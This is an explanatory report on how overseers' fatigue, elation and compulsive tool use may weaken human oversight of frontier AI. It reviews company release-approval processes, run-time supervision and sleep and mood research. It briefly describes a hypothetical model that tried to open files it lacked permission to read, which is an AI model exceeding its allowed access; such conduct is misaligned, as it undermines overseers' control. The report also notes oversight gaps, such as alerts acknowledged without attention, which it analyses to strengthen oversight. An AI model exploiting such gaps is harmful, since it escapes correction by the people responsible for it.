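# The affective state of human overseers and the reliability of AI oversight

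## What is an overseer's affective state, and which approvals depend on it?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor AI systems, judge their risks and intervene when the risks are too high. Companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, rely on it both before they release a system and while it is running. Researchers have mostly studied whether overseers have enough information, skill and authority. Overseers' judgment may also depend on their state at the time: how much they have slept, how elated they are, and how hard they find it to stop using the technology.

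In a hypothetical case, the head of safety at an AI company must decide at half past eleven on a Thursday night whether to approve the release of a new model. She has slept about five hours a night since Sunday. The week has gone well, the model has scored higher than its predecessor on nearly every test, and her colleagues are already celebrating. She has also spent most evenings building things with the model, staying up later than she meant to. But in 3 of 200 test runs, the model tried to open files it had no permission to read. Two more days of testing would probably show whether the test was faulty or the model tends to do this. She decides the test was faulty and approves the release. She may well be right, but nobody, including her, can tell whether she would have approved it after a full night's sleep.

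Companies sometimes reach judgments of this kind at night. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. It had reached that conclusion "last night", after a few days of evaluations. We can't infer from the hour how rested those people were, and their conclusion was cautious.

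### The terms

An overseer is an approver or a supervisor. An approver is a person who decides whether an AI system is released or put to a new use. A supervisor watches a running AI agent and permits or stops its individual actions.

An overseer's affective state is their current mood, arousal and craving. It differs from lasting traits and skills, so hiring cautious people does not guarantee careful oversight. A cautious person can still be reckless on a given evening. Sleep loss is not an emotion, but it changes how people feel and judge, so this report uses "condition" to mean a person's affective state together with fatigue and sleep loss.

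Experiments distinguish between two forms of sleep loss. Total sleep deprivation means staying awake for a whole night or longer. Sleep restriction means sleeping less than one needs for one or more nights, as the head of safety has done. Compulsive use means continuing to use a tool despite intending to stop and despite harm to sleep, health or work. Her few late nights with the model do not prove compulsive use, but it might begin that way. Some industries address such risks with fitness-for-duty rules, which formally require a person to be rested, sober and well enough for a safety-critical task.

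### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, normally make the final decision on Risk Reports and on the development or release plans that follow from them. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July 8, the company's experts draft a report every three to six months on what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues criticise the draft before the two decide. Reports do not appear with every new model, but the officer's standing duties include approving individual development and release decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the board, usually learn of the decision on a report afterwards. They must also give their approval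 when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway.

OpenAI involves a larger group in the decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The group also assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).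 On September 1, it was still applying the existing version, under which it designated Astra as its first model with critical cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI has since moved some decisions to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The Chinese financial reporter 卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not help draft the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each has a veto. OpenAI was still implementing these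 guidelines when it published them.

For Google DeepMind, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, along with a council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The company also requires safety cases, which are checkable arguments that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the rule that a model reaching certain danger thresholds goes on general release only if a corporate governance body approves its safety case. By September 2025, the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 17. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but finds its new governance section thin and the framework still dependent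 on internal judgment.

So a small number of senior people decide whether to approve a model, and most of them work at the company that built it. They are likely to share the company's launch schedule and some of the late nights and excitement that come with it.

### Permission while the system runs

Decisions at run time are smaller and far more frequent than decisions about releases. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, may request approval before deleting files, sending a message or spending money. The supervisor often answers alone and within seconds, perhaps for the fiftieth time that day. A release can usually wait until the morning, but the agent's work stops if the supervisor postpones every answer.

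Companies have begun to automate part of the process of stopping an AI model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the safeguards OpenAI described in November 2026 include an automatic halt if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and a mechanism that ends a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If a person gives that instruction, the 35 seconds start only after the person has noticed that something is wrong.

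Under OpenAI's training guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. A supervisor who has fallen asleep therefore delays training but leaves the safeguard intact. A drowsy supervisor who acknowledges the alert without taking it in is more dangerous, because the acknowledgement prevents the pause.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

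What does a person need in order to do this work well? The most useful answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a conceptual paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

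- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any course of action open to them and, having decided, follow through.
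- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is needed depends on the setting. On the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If tiredness had seriously weakened the approver's self-control when she signed at half past eleven, the company would have her name on the decision, but she would lack part of what makes a person morally responsible for it.

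Sterz and colleagues give severe sleep deprivation, intoxication and seizures as examples of lost self-control, along with a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The other abilities often depend on self-control, since someone who cannot keep their attention on a report will not learn what is in it. They also list exhaustion among the factors that inhibit oversight. In their overview, it weakens epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions and leaves only causal power unaffected, so an exhausted approver can still release a model.

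Like exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias can make oversight less reliable. Time pressure can keep a person from learning enough, and in extreme cases from acting at all. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, becomes more likely the more reliable the machine has been. All three can occur together on a launch night, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused a mistake.

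Elation and craving are not among the sixteen factors in Sterz and colleagues' overview, which they do not present as complete. Elation fits awkwardly under self-control, because an elated person can still decide and follow through. Any harm it does probably comes from making a warning look less serious, which is closer to a failure of epistemic access. Compulsive use matches the definition of lost self-control almost word for word, because the person decides to stop and does not. But that failure concerns the use of the tool, and it may or may not carry over into decisions about the tool.

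Two later papers adopt the four conditions but set a stricter standard for self-control. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the conditions as assets that an organisation must protect against attack, and says that fatigue or intoxication may impair self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes self-control as not being "fatigued or drunk". Both credit the condition to the 2024 paper but drop its word "severely", so the stricter standard rests on paraphrase and not on new evidence about tired overseers. The difference matters a good deal in practice. An overseer who has slept five hours a night for four nights is surely fatigued, but it is debatable whether they are severely sleep deprived, and a conceptual argument cannot settle how much this impairs their judgment.

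Ditz and colleagues note that "human oversight" usually refers to people who oversee a system at run time, so applying the four conditions to release decisions stretches them somewhat. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, makes this easier to defend because its definition of oversight includes slow, high-stakes deliberation. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers watch for patterns and redesign or retrain the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A release decision resembles the two slower kinds more closely than the real-time one, though it comes before ordinary use has produced any patterns to watch.

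Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting who oversees what. Its suggested entries for personnel are abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions. A company using it for the invented case could truthfully describe its head of safety as competent, authorised, responsible and well-meaning. The suggested entries are only examples, so the company could add one about sleep, but the template doesn't suggest it.

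### Seeing less, or demanding less

An overseer can err by approving something unsafe (a miss) or by blocking something safe (a false alarm). Poor condition could change the number of each through two different mechanisms.

One route is a loss of sensitivity, meaning how well a person tells unsafe cases from safe ones. The other is a shift in the approval threshold, meaning how much evidence of danger the person needs before saying no. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 requests from an agent, of which 20 are unsafe. Well rested, she blocks 16 of the unsafe requests and 8 of the safe ones. If she loses sensitivity, she might block only 12 unsafe requests and 16 safe ones. If her threshold shifts so that she needs stronger evidence to object, she can still tell the requests apart about as well as before, but she might block only 11 unsafe requests and 2 safe ones. The number of unsafe requests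 she misses roughly doubles in both cases, from 4 to 8 or 9, while the number of safe requests she blocks rises from 8 to 16 in the first case and falls to 2 in the second.

Gaube and colleagues likewise describe monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems to warrant intervening. Lapses of attention can make them miss a cue, and the downsides they expect from an error or an intervention affect how they interpret it. Attention seems to mainly affect sensitivity, and the expected downsides the threshold. Sleep loss might affect either.

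The two failures also look different from outside. A supervisor who has lost sensitivity blocks harmless work, which annoys people. One whose threshold has moved seems to have become quicker and easier to deal with, and a manager who counts only delays and complaints would see this as an improvement. To tell the failures apart, someone has to find out later which of the approved and blocked actions were unsafe. This is feasible with hundreds of run-time decisions. But a company makes only a few major release decisions a year, and if it holds a model back, it may never learn whether the model was dangerous.

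### When condition is a hidden variable

A hidden variable here is a factor that affects how reliable oversight is but that the people who rely on the oversight do not record. Both conditions are necessary. Managers who know that an approver has been awake for 24 hours can discount her approval or ask for another one, and leaving her sleep out of the file does no harm if it doesn't affect her judgment.

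Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover threat models, test results, safeguards, and the reasoning about risks and benefits, but not the condition of the people who weighed them. The same policy bars outside reviewers from having financial interests in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, so Anthropic is willing to regulate personal circumstances that it thinks could distort a judgment. A board member who reads the report can check its arguments and may notice a bad one. But the report mostly wouldn't reveal that a tired overseer had applied a lower standard than usual that night, because a rested person could sign for the same reasons.

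The first half is an empirical question and much harder to answer. Many things about an approver go unrecorded, such as a quarrel at breakfast or the start of a cold, and nobody proposes to log them all. An approver's condition deserves separate attention only if it changes how often they miss problems by enough to matter alongside ordinary differences in skill, evidence and incentives.

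## How does sleep loss change people's judgment of risk?

Sleep loss could make an overseer miss a danger in three ways. Their attention might lapse, so they never notice the warning. They might notice it but accept more risk than they would after a good night's sleep. Or they might learn too little from earlier bad outcomes. Laboratory evidence that sleep loss causes lapses of attention is strong, but the evidence on whether it makes people more willing to take risks is contradictory. Several experiments suggest that sleepy people learn less from bad outcomes, but the effect is inconsistent and doesn't always make their choices worse.

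### Lapses of attention

Researchers usually measure attention with the Psychomotor Vigilance Task. For five or ten minutes, a signal appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the participant presses a button as fast as possible each time. A response that takes more than half a second counts as a lapse. For *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (2015), Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu gave the test to volunteers in Singapore, once after a full night in bed and once after a night without sleep. Among the 18 people with usable results, the average number of lapses rose from 0.56 to 7.67.

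The decline in attention depends on the time of day as well as on time awake. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024) kept 13 healthy adults awake in dim light for 39 hours and tested them every two hours. Attention held fairly steady for the first 16 hours. Lapses became more frequent from 19.5 hours, peaked in the morning after the missed night, and then fell somewhat but stayed above the previous day's level.

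Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 19.5 hours at half past two the next morning. The head of safety in the invented case signed at half past eleven, which would be too early for this effect if she had been sleeping normally. But the effects of short nights accumulate. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which sustained attention and processing speed worsened progressively over 14 days with four or six hours in bed per night.

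A lapse in attention of a second or two hardly matters to an approver, who can reread what they missed, but it matters more to a supervisor watching an agent that acts without waiting for permission.

### Appetite for risk

The best-known evidence that tired people take more risks comes from *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), by Vinod Venkatraman, Michael Chee and colleagues. They scanned the brains of 26 young adults who gambled after 24 hours awake. When the participants chose the riskier gamble, activity rose more than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards. When they lost, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex responded less than usual. In a second experiment, 13 people only watched the results of a computer's choices, and their insula also responded less to losses.

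The researchers interpreted participants' brain activity as showing that sleepless people expect more from a gamble and feel its losses less. However, the number of high-risk choices did not increase, according to *Sleep deprivation can threaten competent decision making*, a press release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Chee suggested in the release that the brain responses might foreshadow worse decisions.

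In a 2011 *Journal of Neuroscience* paper, the group reported a change in behaviour after sleep loss. The 29 volunteers, whose average age was 22, were given gambles with five possible outcomes, a mix of gains and losses, and could alter the gambles in their own favour. They mostly protected themselves against losses after a normal night's sleep, but tended to go for larger gains after a night without sleep. Duke Health's *Sleep-Deprived People Make Risky Decisions Based on Too Much Optimism* adds that not everyone showed this shift.

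Scientific American's *Short on sleep, the brain optimistically favors long odds* reports that the participants' attention also declined overnight, but that this decline was unrelated to the change in their gambling. If so, coffee might make a tired approver alert again without restoring her judgment. Venkatraman drew much the same conclusion, but it is an inference from the lack of a correlation in 29 people, and the study did not test coffee.

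Mullette-Gillman and colleagues tested the appetite for risk more directly. Their 29 participants made hundreds of choices between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $3 for sure or a 50% chance of $8. The researchers worked out how much higher than the certain sum a gamble's average payout had to be for a person to take it half the time. Rested participants required a premium of 48% and sleepless ones 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Preferences did not change significantly for gambles with possible losses or unknown odds, and neither did loss aversion, meaning how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. The researchers note that Venkatraman's group also found no change in loss aversion in 2011.

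Sleep loss did change which information people used. Suppose the certain sum is $3. A 25% chance of $42 is worth $10.50 on average, while a 75% chance of $5.20 is worth only $3.90. A person who works out the average payoff will prefer the first gamble, and a person who looks only at the chance of winning will prefer the second. After a sleepless night, average payoff explained 15% of the variation in choices, down from 19%, and the chance of winning explained 23%, up from 19%. These shifts were small and appeared only for gains. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues suggest that focusing on the chance of winning could also have produced the apparent optimism in the 2011 experiment. In their experiment, unlike the earlier one, people whose reactions slowed more also changed strategy more.

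In *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback*, Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues (2019) found no effect from shorter sleep loss. They had 25 people in Stockholm spend two nights with about eight hours of sleep and two with no more than four hours in bed. Participants then received a sum of money and could either keep part of it or gamble for all of it, with the same average payoff. They did not learn how their gambles turned out. They felt much sleepier when short of sleep, but gambled in 37.1% of trials, compared with 39.8% when rested. The researchers calculated that the data were between three and four times as likely if sleep restriction had no effect as if it had one. But with so few people, a true increase in gambling of four or five percentage points remains possible.

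In Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues' experiment, people were more cautious after losing sleep. They pumped up balloons on a screen, earning a hypothetical dollar for each pump and losing the money if the balloon burst. They pumped most after 5.5 hours awake and least after 29.5 hours. These two sessions were 24 hours apart, so the time of day cannot explain the difference. Boredom might explain it, because by the later session the participants had inflated hundreds of balloons for no real money.

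Averages may also hide opposite changes in men and women. Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015), in *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*, had 16 male and 16 female students choose between lotteries with prizes of up to €15. After a sleepless night, the men chose riskier lotteries than when rested and the women chose safer ones. Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022), in *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction*, found a similar pattern among 47 adults, but it depended on whether they stood to win or lose money. Women became more cautious when there was money to win, both after a sleepless night and after four nights of four hours in bed. Men took more risks when there was money to lose, but only after the sleepless night.

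This might explain why some mixed groups show no change. But the subgroups are small (only ten men in the 2022 experiment went through the sleepless night), and a similar earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the opposite. Lim and colleagues report that a sleepless night in that experiment made people less cautious about gains and less willing to gamble over losses. They suspect the results conflict because the gambles differed too much, since even the safer option in the earlier experiment could pay nothing. If a change of that size in the stakes can reverse the result, we can't tell from these experiments whether a tired approver would be more or less cautious.

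### Learning from bad outcomes

The third possibility is that sleepy people notice a bad result but don't change their behaviour enough. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students in Beijing awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game seven times. In each of 18 rounds, a student bet on one, two, three or four numbers. A bet on one number won or lost 1,000 yuan, with an average loss of 667. Bets on two numbers lost 167 yuan on average, bets on three broke even and bets on four gained 33.

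Students who won with a sensible bet tended to stay with it, whether or not they were rested. But as the experiment went on, they became less likely to switch to a sensible bet after losing with a bad one. Their overall scores were also lower at 20, 32 and 36 hours than at the start. Slower reactions accounted for part of this decline.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues had no comparison group that slept. The students were already using losses less at the eight-hour test, at three in the afternoon of an ordinary day, so lost sleep cannot have caused that part of the decline. Repetition is a more likely cause. After 36 hours, when the students were most tired, the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. They also knew the odds throughout, so they had nothing new to learn from a loss, and the game may have measured how much losing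 bothered them.

Lim and colleagues describe two other experiments, in which people had to learn which signals to respond to and then adapt when the rule was reversed. In the first, participants awake for 62 hours learned more poorly both before and after the reversal, and their skin reacted less to feedback. The second used a version that put less strain on memory and found the same weaker skin reaction after 30.5 hours awake. Neither experiment shows that sleep loss impairs people's response to bad news more than their response to good news.

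To separate the two, researchers fit a simple model of learning to people's choices. It assumes that a person holds an estimate Q of how good an option is, between 0 and 1, and revises it after each result R, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

new Q = old Q + η × (R − old Q)

The learning rate η determines how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose a person rates an option at 0.5 and it brings no reward. A learning rate of 0.8 lowers the estimate to 0.1, while a rate of 0.4 lowers it only to 0.3. Someone with a lower rate for bad results than for good ones therefore stays too optimistic.

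In *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020) had 32 participants learn which of two Japanese characters was more likely to be "correct". After two nights with four hours of sleep each, participants had a lower learning rate for negative feedback than when rested. But the lower rate did not appear in the first block of trials, and participants later applied what they had learned about as well as when rested.

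In a 2025 experiment by Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 36 people were to spend seven nights with nine hours in bed and seven with five. They then chose repeatedly between two islands, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time, and these odds occasionally swapped. After the short nights, participants responded more strongly to rewards and chose more randomly, but their response to missing rewards did not change and they picked the better island just as often. The researchers argue that learning more from good results can have the same effect on behaviour as learning less from bad ones, because the effect depends on the gap between the two learning rates. That is fair, but it makes ignoring bad news only one possible explanation for how sleepy people choose.

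### Why the experiments disagree

Many experiments on risk also measure learning. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, people draw cards from several decks and have to discover that the decks with the largest wins lose money in the long run. Sleep-deprived players keep drawing from these decks for longer than rested players. They may have become more willing to take risks, or they may not have learned which decks lose money.

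*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* argues for the second explanation. It compares sleepless people with patients who have amnesia. Both groups reason logically about as well as usual but have trouble linking a choice to its outcome and using that link later. Sundelin and colleagues withheld feedback for this reason. They count three other small experiments without feedback in which a sleepless night had no effect on gambling. Venkatraman's experiments are exceptions, but according to Sundelin and colleagues, people in those experiments could not decline to gamble.

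*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) calls the general problem "task impurity". Each task draws on a different mix of abilities, such as memory and self-restraint, and sleep loss may not affect them all equally. The paper reviews 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen studies found that sleep loss impaired decisions, six found no significant effect, and one found that people took less risk. Three of the six that found no significant effect were about economic choices, such as how long to wait for a larger reward.

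Counting the studies as sixteen to six would be misleading, because the review does not combine effect sizes, so a large change counts for no more than a barely detectable one. About two fifths of the participants come from two studies that did not assign anyone to lose sleep. One surveyed 371 sports officials about how well they thought they made decisions, and the other compared 536 people who already slept differently. Another of the 25 studies is a case study of one airship captain. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues also treat participants who pumped the balloon less as having made better decisions, although pumping less can simply mean earning less.

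*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites an older review that found a link between sleep loss and riskier decisions in 25 of 32 studies. The 2025 reviewers suggest a meta-analysis to pool the effect sizes, but none seems to have appeared since. Individual results still point more to random choices than to risky ones. In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, published in August 2026, one sleepless night made choices slightly more random without changing how much risk people took.

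### Several short nights or one sleepless night

Experimenters prefer to study a single night without sleep because it is quick and easy to supervise. People with demanding jobs are more likely to sleep five or six hours a night for a week. This may impair their decisions more than a sleepless night would, even though they lose less sleep each night.

Three of the studies in the 2025 review compared going entirely without sleep with having several short nights, and two of them found a larger effect after the short nights. In one, a sleepless night didn't change how much information people gathered before deciding or how much risk they took, whereas five nights of five hours' sleep made people more impulsive and more willing to take risks. Different people went through each condition, so the comparison is indirect. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues describe another experiment in which the same people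 went through both. The participants took more financial risks during seven nights of restricted sleep, but not after a later 40 hours awake.

In the other study in the review, 46 participants had to combine the initial odds of something with a new piece of evidence, a skill that approvers need. They relied less on both after four nights of four hours in bed, but showed no significant change after one sleepless night. Lim, Bennett and Drummond, summarising several of their group's experiments of this type, say that sleep restriction made people give less weight to new evidence and more to the initial odds.

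People usually notice a sleepless night and may compensate by trying harder for a few hours. That might be why its effects on decisions are sometimes smaller, but the experiments do not establish this. Short nights are not always harmful either. Losing one hour a night for six nights had no significant effect on 93 people in a gambling task. Sundelin and colleagues found no change in their participants after two nights of four hours, and *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*, also from August 2026, reports little effect on teenagers who spent 6.4 hours in bed instead of 9.5. The effects seem to appear after roughly four or more nights of four to five hours. The head of safety's sleep is at the edge of that range.

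### From gambling tasks to a release review

A release review involves a lot of optional work. An approver can read the appendix or skip it, and can ask for the logs of a suspicious test or accept the summary. In experiments with 77 young adults, Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (*Sleep Deprivation Effects on Monetary Rewards*, 2013) found that sleep loss made people less willing to work for a reward, though no less willing to wait for one. A more recent experiment, cited by Lim, Bennett and Drummond, found that people short of sleep avoided mental effort even when they performed as well as before. This reluctance to make an effort probably carries over to oversight better than any result about gambling. The head of safety could finish that night by deciding that the test was faulty, while the other explanation meant two more days of work. A tired approver might accept the easier explanation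 to avoid the extra work, without being any more willing to take risks.

The findings about information also apply to her, though less certainly. She had good reason to think the model was safe before she saw the 3 bad runs in 200, and the experiments on short nights suggest that she would give this new evidence too little weight. If she also relied on the easiest number to use, she would focus on the 98.5% pass rate and spend less time on how much damage the other 1.5% of runs could do. However, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found the shift to simpler information only for gains, and a safety review is mostly about losses.

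Random choices and lapses of attention would make an overseer worse at telling harmful models from harmless ones, whereas a greater appetite for risk would lower her threshold for approval. Sleep loss seems more likely to impair her ability to tell models apart, because the evidence that it makes judgment noisier is more consistent than the evidence that it makes people bolder. A tired overseer may therefore sometimes delay a harmless model as well as approve a harmful one.

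The results about feedback apply mainly to supervisors, who may soon see what an agent did with a permission, much as a gambler learns within a second whether a bet has paid off. An approver may wait months to learn whether a release was a mistake, or never find out, so an inability to learn from immediate feedback would hardly affect her. She might still fail to apply what an earlier incident taught her, but these tasks do not measure that.

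The gambling experiments are the least useful guide to an approver's decisions. Most had stated odds and small stakes, and the players risked only their own winnings. An approver has to estimate the odds, and much of the possible harm would fall on other people. She can also postpone the decision, which resembles taking the safe option in Sundelin and colleagues' experiment, where short sleep made no difference. But postponing can keep colleagues waiting to launch, a pressure the gamblers did not face.

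Most participants were also healthy people in their twenties, working alone and often without caffeine. Experience and caffeine might protect a senior approver, or longer hours and greater pressure might make their judgment worse. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect entirely, since 107 nurses in the 2025 review did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task after a night shift than after a day shift. Ferrara and colleagues describe a market simulation, which is the task that most resembles an executive's work. After 36 hours awake, players repeated the same kinds of decisions without taking in earlier results and ran up large financial losses.

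## Do elation and recent success make people accept more risk?

A good mood seems to make dangers look less likely, but in most experiments it doesn't make people gamble more. In the largest test, with 7,000 participants, happiness had no effect on risk-taking. These experiments used mild moods unrelated to the decision, such as the pleasure of a free bag of candy. An approver's elation may be much stronger, and it is often about the system she has to judge.

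### Four accounts of mood and risk

Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of how a good mood could change a risky decision, and they don't all predict the same behaviour.

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how dangerous something is by how much they like it. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues used it to explain why people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe. In experiments published in 2000, they told people only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, and many participants then rated its risks lower. Time pressure strengthened the tendency to see useful things as safe.

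In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that people can judge a danger correctly and still act on a feeling that doesn't match their judgment. For example, people with phobias often fear things they know pose little danger. Feelings depend on how vividly a person can imagine an outcome, and only weakly on its probability. An elated person might therefore estimate a risk correctly and take it anyway, because it doesn't worry them.

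Lerner and Keltner argue that dividing emotions into good and bad is too crude, because each emotion brings its own way of interpreting events. In their appraisal account, happiness and anger both come with a sense of certainty and control, so both should make people optimistic about risks. Fear comes with uncertainty and should make them pessimistic.

The psychologist Alice Isen proposed that happy people try to stay happy, which psychologists call mood maintenance. A loss would spoil their good mood as well as take their money, so they should be more careful than other people when a serious loss is possible.

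Most of the experiments study incidental emotions, which are feelings unrelated to the decision. This makes it easier to show that the feeling changed behaviour, but it leaves out people like the head of safety in the invented case, who is pleased with the model she is judging. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that a feeling loses much or all of its influence when people trace it to something irrelevant, but she would have no such reason to discount hers.

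### Does a good mood make danger look less likely?

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read newspaper stories and then estimate various risks. Loewenstein and colleagues report that those who had read sad stories gave higher estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than those who had read happy ones. The subject of the story made no difference; for example, an account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of natural hazards.

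If a mood lowers all of a person's estimates by a similar proportion, it shifts her approval threshold but leaves her sensitivity unchanged. Suppose an approver delays any release that she thinks has more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and elation lowers all her estimates by a fifth. She now puts a model that she would normally put at 20% at 16%, and still delays it. If she would normally put a model at 6%, her estimate drops to 4.8%, and she approves it. An effect of this size would change her decisions only in close cases.

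More recent evidence also connects happiness with optimism. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans. Participants reported how happy, angry, fearful and hopeful they generally were, then rated their chances, compared with other people's, of experiencing 23 events, from having a heart attack to doubling their income. Happier people were more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.46. But happiness had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether people preferred a risky or a safe response to an imaginary pandemic. A weak link appeared when the researchers adjusted for anger and fear, and disappeared when they also included hope.

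These results concern lasting traits, so they can't show how a single evening of elation affects a person. Happier people may also have good reason to be optimistic if they are healthier or have better jobs.

The evidence on anger is weaker. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that angry people estimated risks more like happy people than like fearful people. They found the same contrast between fear and anger when they induced those emotions in participants. In the replication by Lu and colleagues, however, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall. They appeared more optimistic only after the researchers adjusted for fear and happiness, since angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy. Angrier people did prefer the risky response to the pandemic a little more often.

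*Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports another experiment, in which participants who had just seen angry faces gambled more when the options were described as gains, and those who had seen fearful faces gambled less. Seeing an angry face is different from being angry, so this is only weak evidence that an approver who is furious with a rival company might be as optimistic as an elated one.

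### Do happy people gamble more?

Isen's early experiments suggested that the effect of a good mood on risk-taking depends on the odds. *Influence of Positive Affect on the Subjective Utility of Gains and Losses* (Isen, Nygren and Ashby, 1988) describes a roulette game that Isen and Patrick ran in 1983. Students bet points that stood for their course credit, and some received a small gift first. Those who received the gift bet more than the others when they had an 83% chance of winning, but less when they had a 17% chance. Isen and Geva later tested a large stake, all ten of a student's chips. The happy students required a higher chance of winning before they would bet, and reported more thoughts about losing.

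To find out why, Isen and colleagues gave 53 students a bag of candy and compared them with 57 students who received none. Each student chose repeatedly between losing 10 points for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 points or losing a larger number, A. A computer varied A to find the loss at which the student had no preference between the two. The researchers set the value v of winning 10 points at +1 and of losing 10 points at −1. At the point of indifference, both options have the same value:

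v(−10) + v(−10) = v(−A) + v(+10)

−2 = v(−A) + 1

v(−A) = −3

On average, a loss of 38.6 points had a value of −3 for students without candy, compared with 33.6 points for students with candy. At the largest loss in the experiment, losing 70 points was as bad for students with candy as losing 86 was for those without. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they valued gains.

The method gives 10 points the same value for everyone, so it measures how quickly losses get worse as they grow, not how bad they feel overall. In other experiments by the same group, happy people thought they were more likely to win. If both findings are right, a good mood makes a loss seem less likely but more painful, and in Isen's games the second effect was stronger. Isen and colleagues say this caution has appeared only when something draws people's attention to a possible loss.

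A good mood may have the opposite effect when people have nothing to lose. In *The effect of mood induction in a risky decision-making task* (1986), participants imagined a series of risky situations. In the first and most personal one, those in a good mood were the most willing to risk a medical operation, and those in a bad mood were the least.

Treffers, Koellinger and Picot, in *In the Mood for Risk?*, varied both mood and stakes in the same experiment. They showed film clips to students in Germany, using *When Harry Met Sally* to induce joy, then had them choose between safer and riskier lotteries. One group received a fixed payment whatever they chose. A second group could win up to €15.40. A third group also had a 1 in 36 chance of multiplying their winnings by a hundred, to as much as €1,540.

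In a study by Treffers and colleagues, joy made participants slightly more willing to take risks when the stakes were low, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.09). It made no detectable difference when the stakes were high. With only 17 joyful people in the high-stakes group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The results therefore neither support nor rule out Isen's finding that happy people become more careful when they have a lot to lose.

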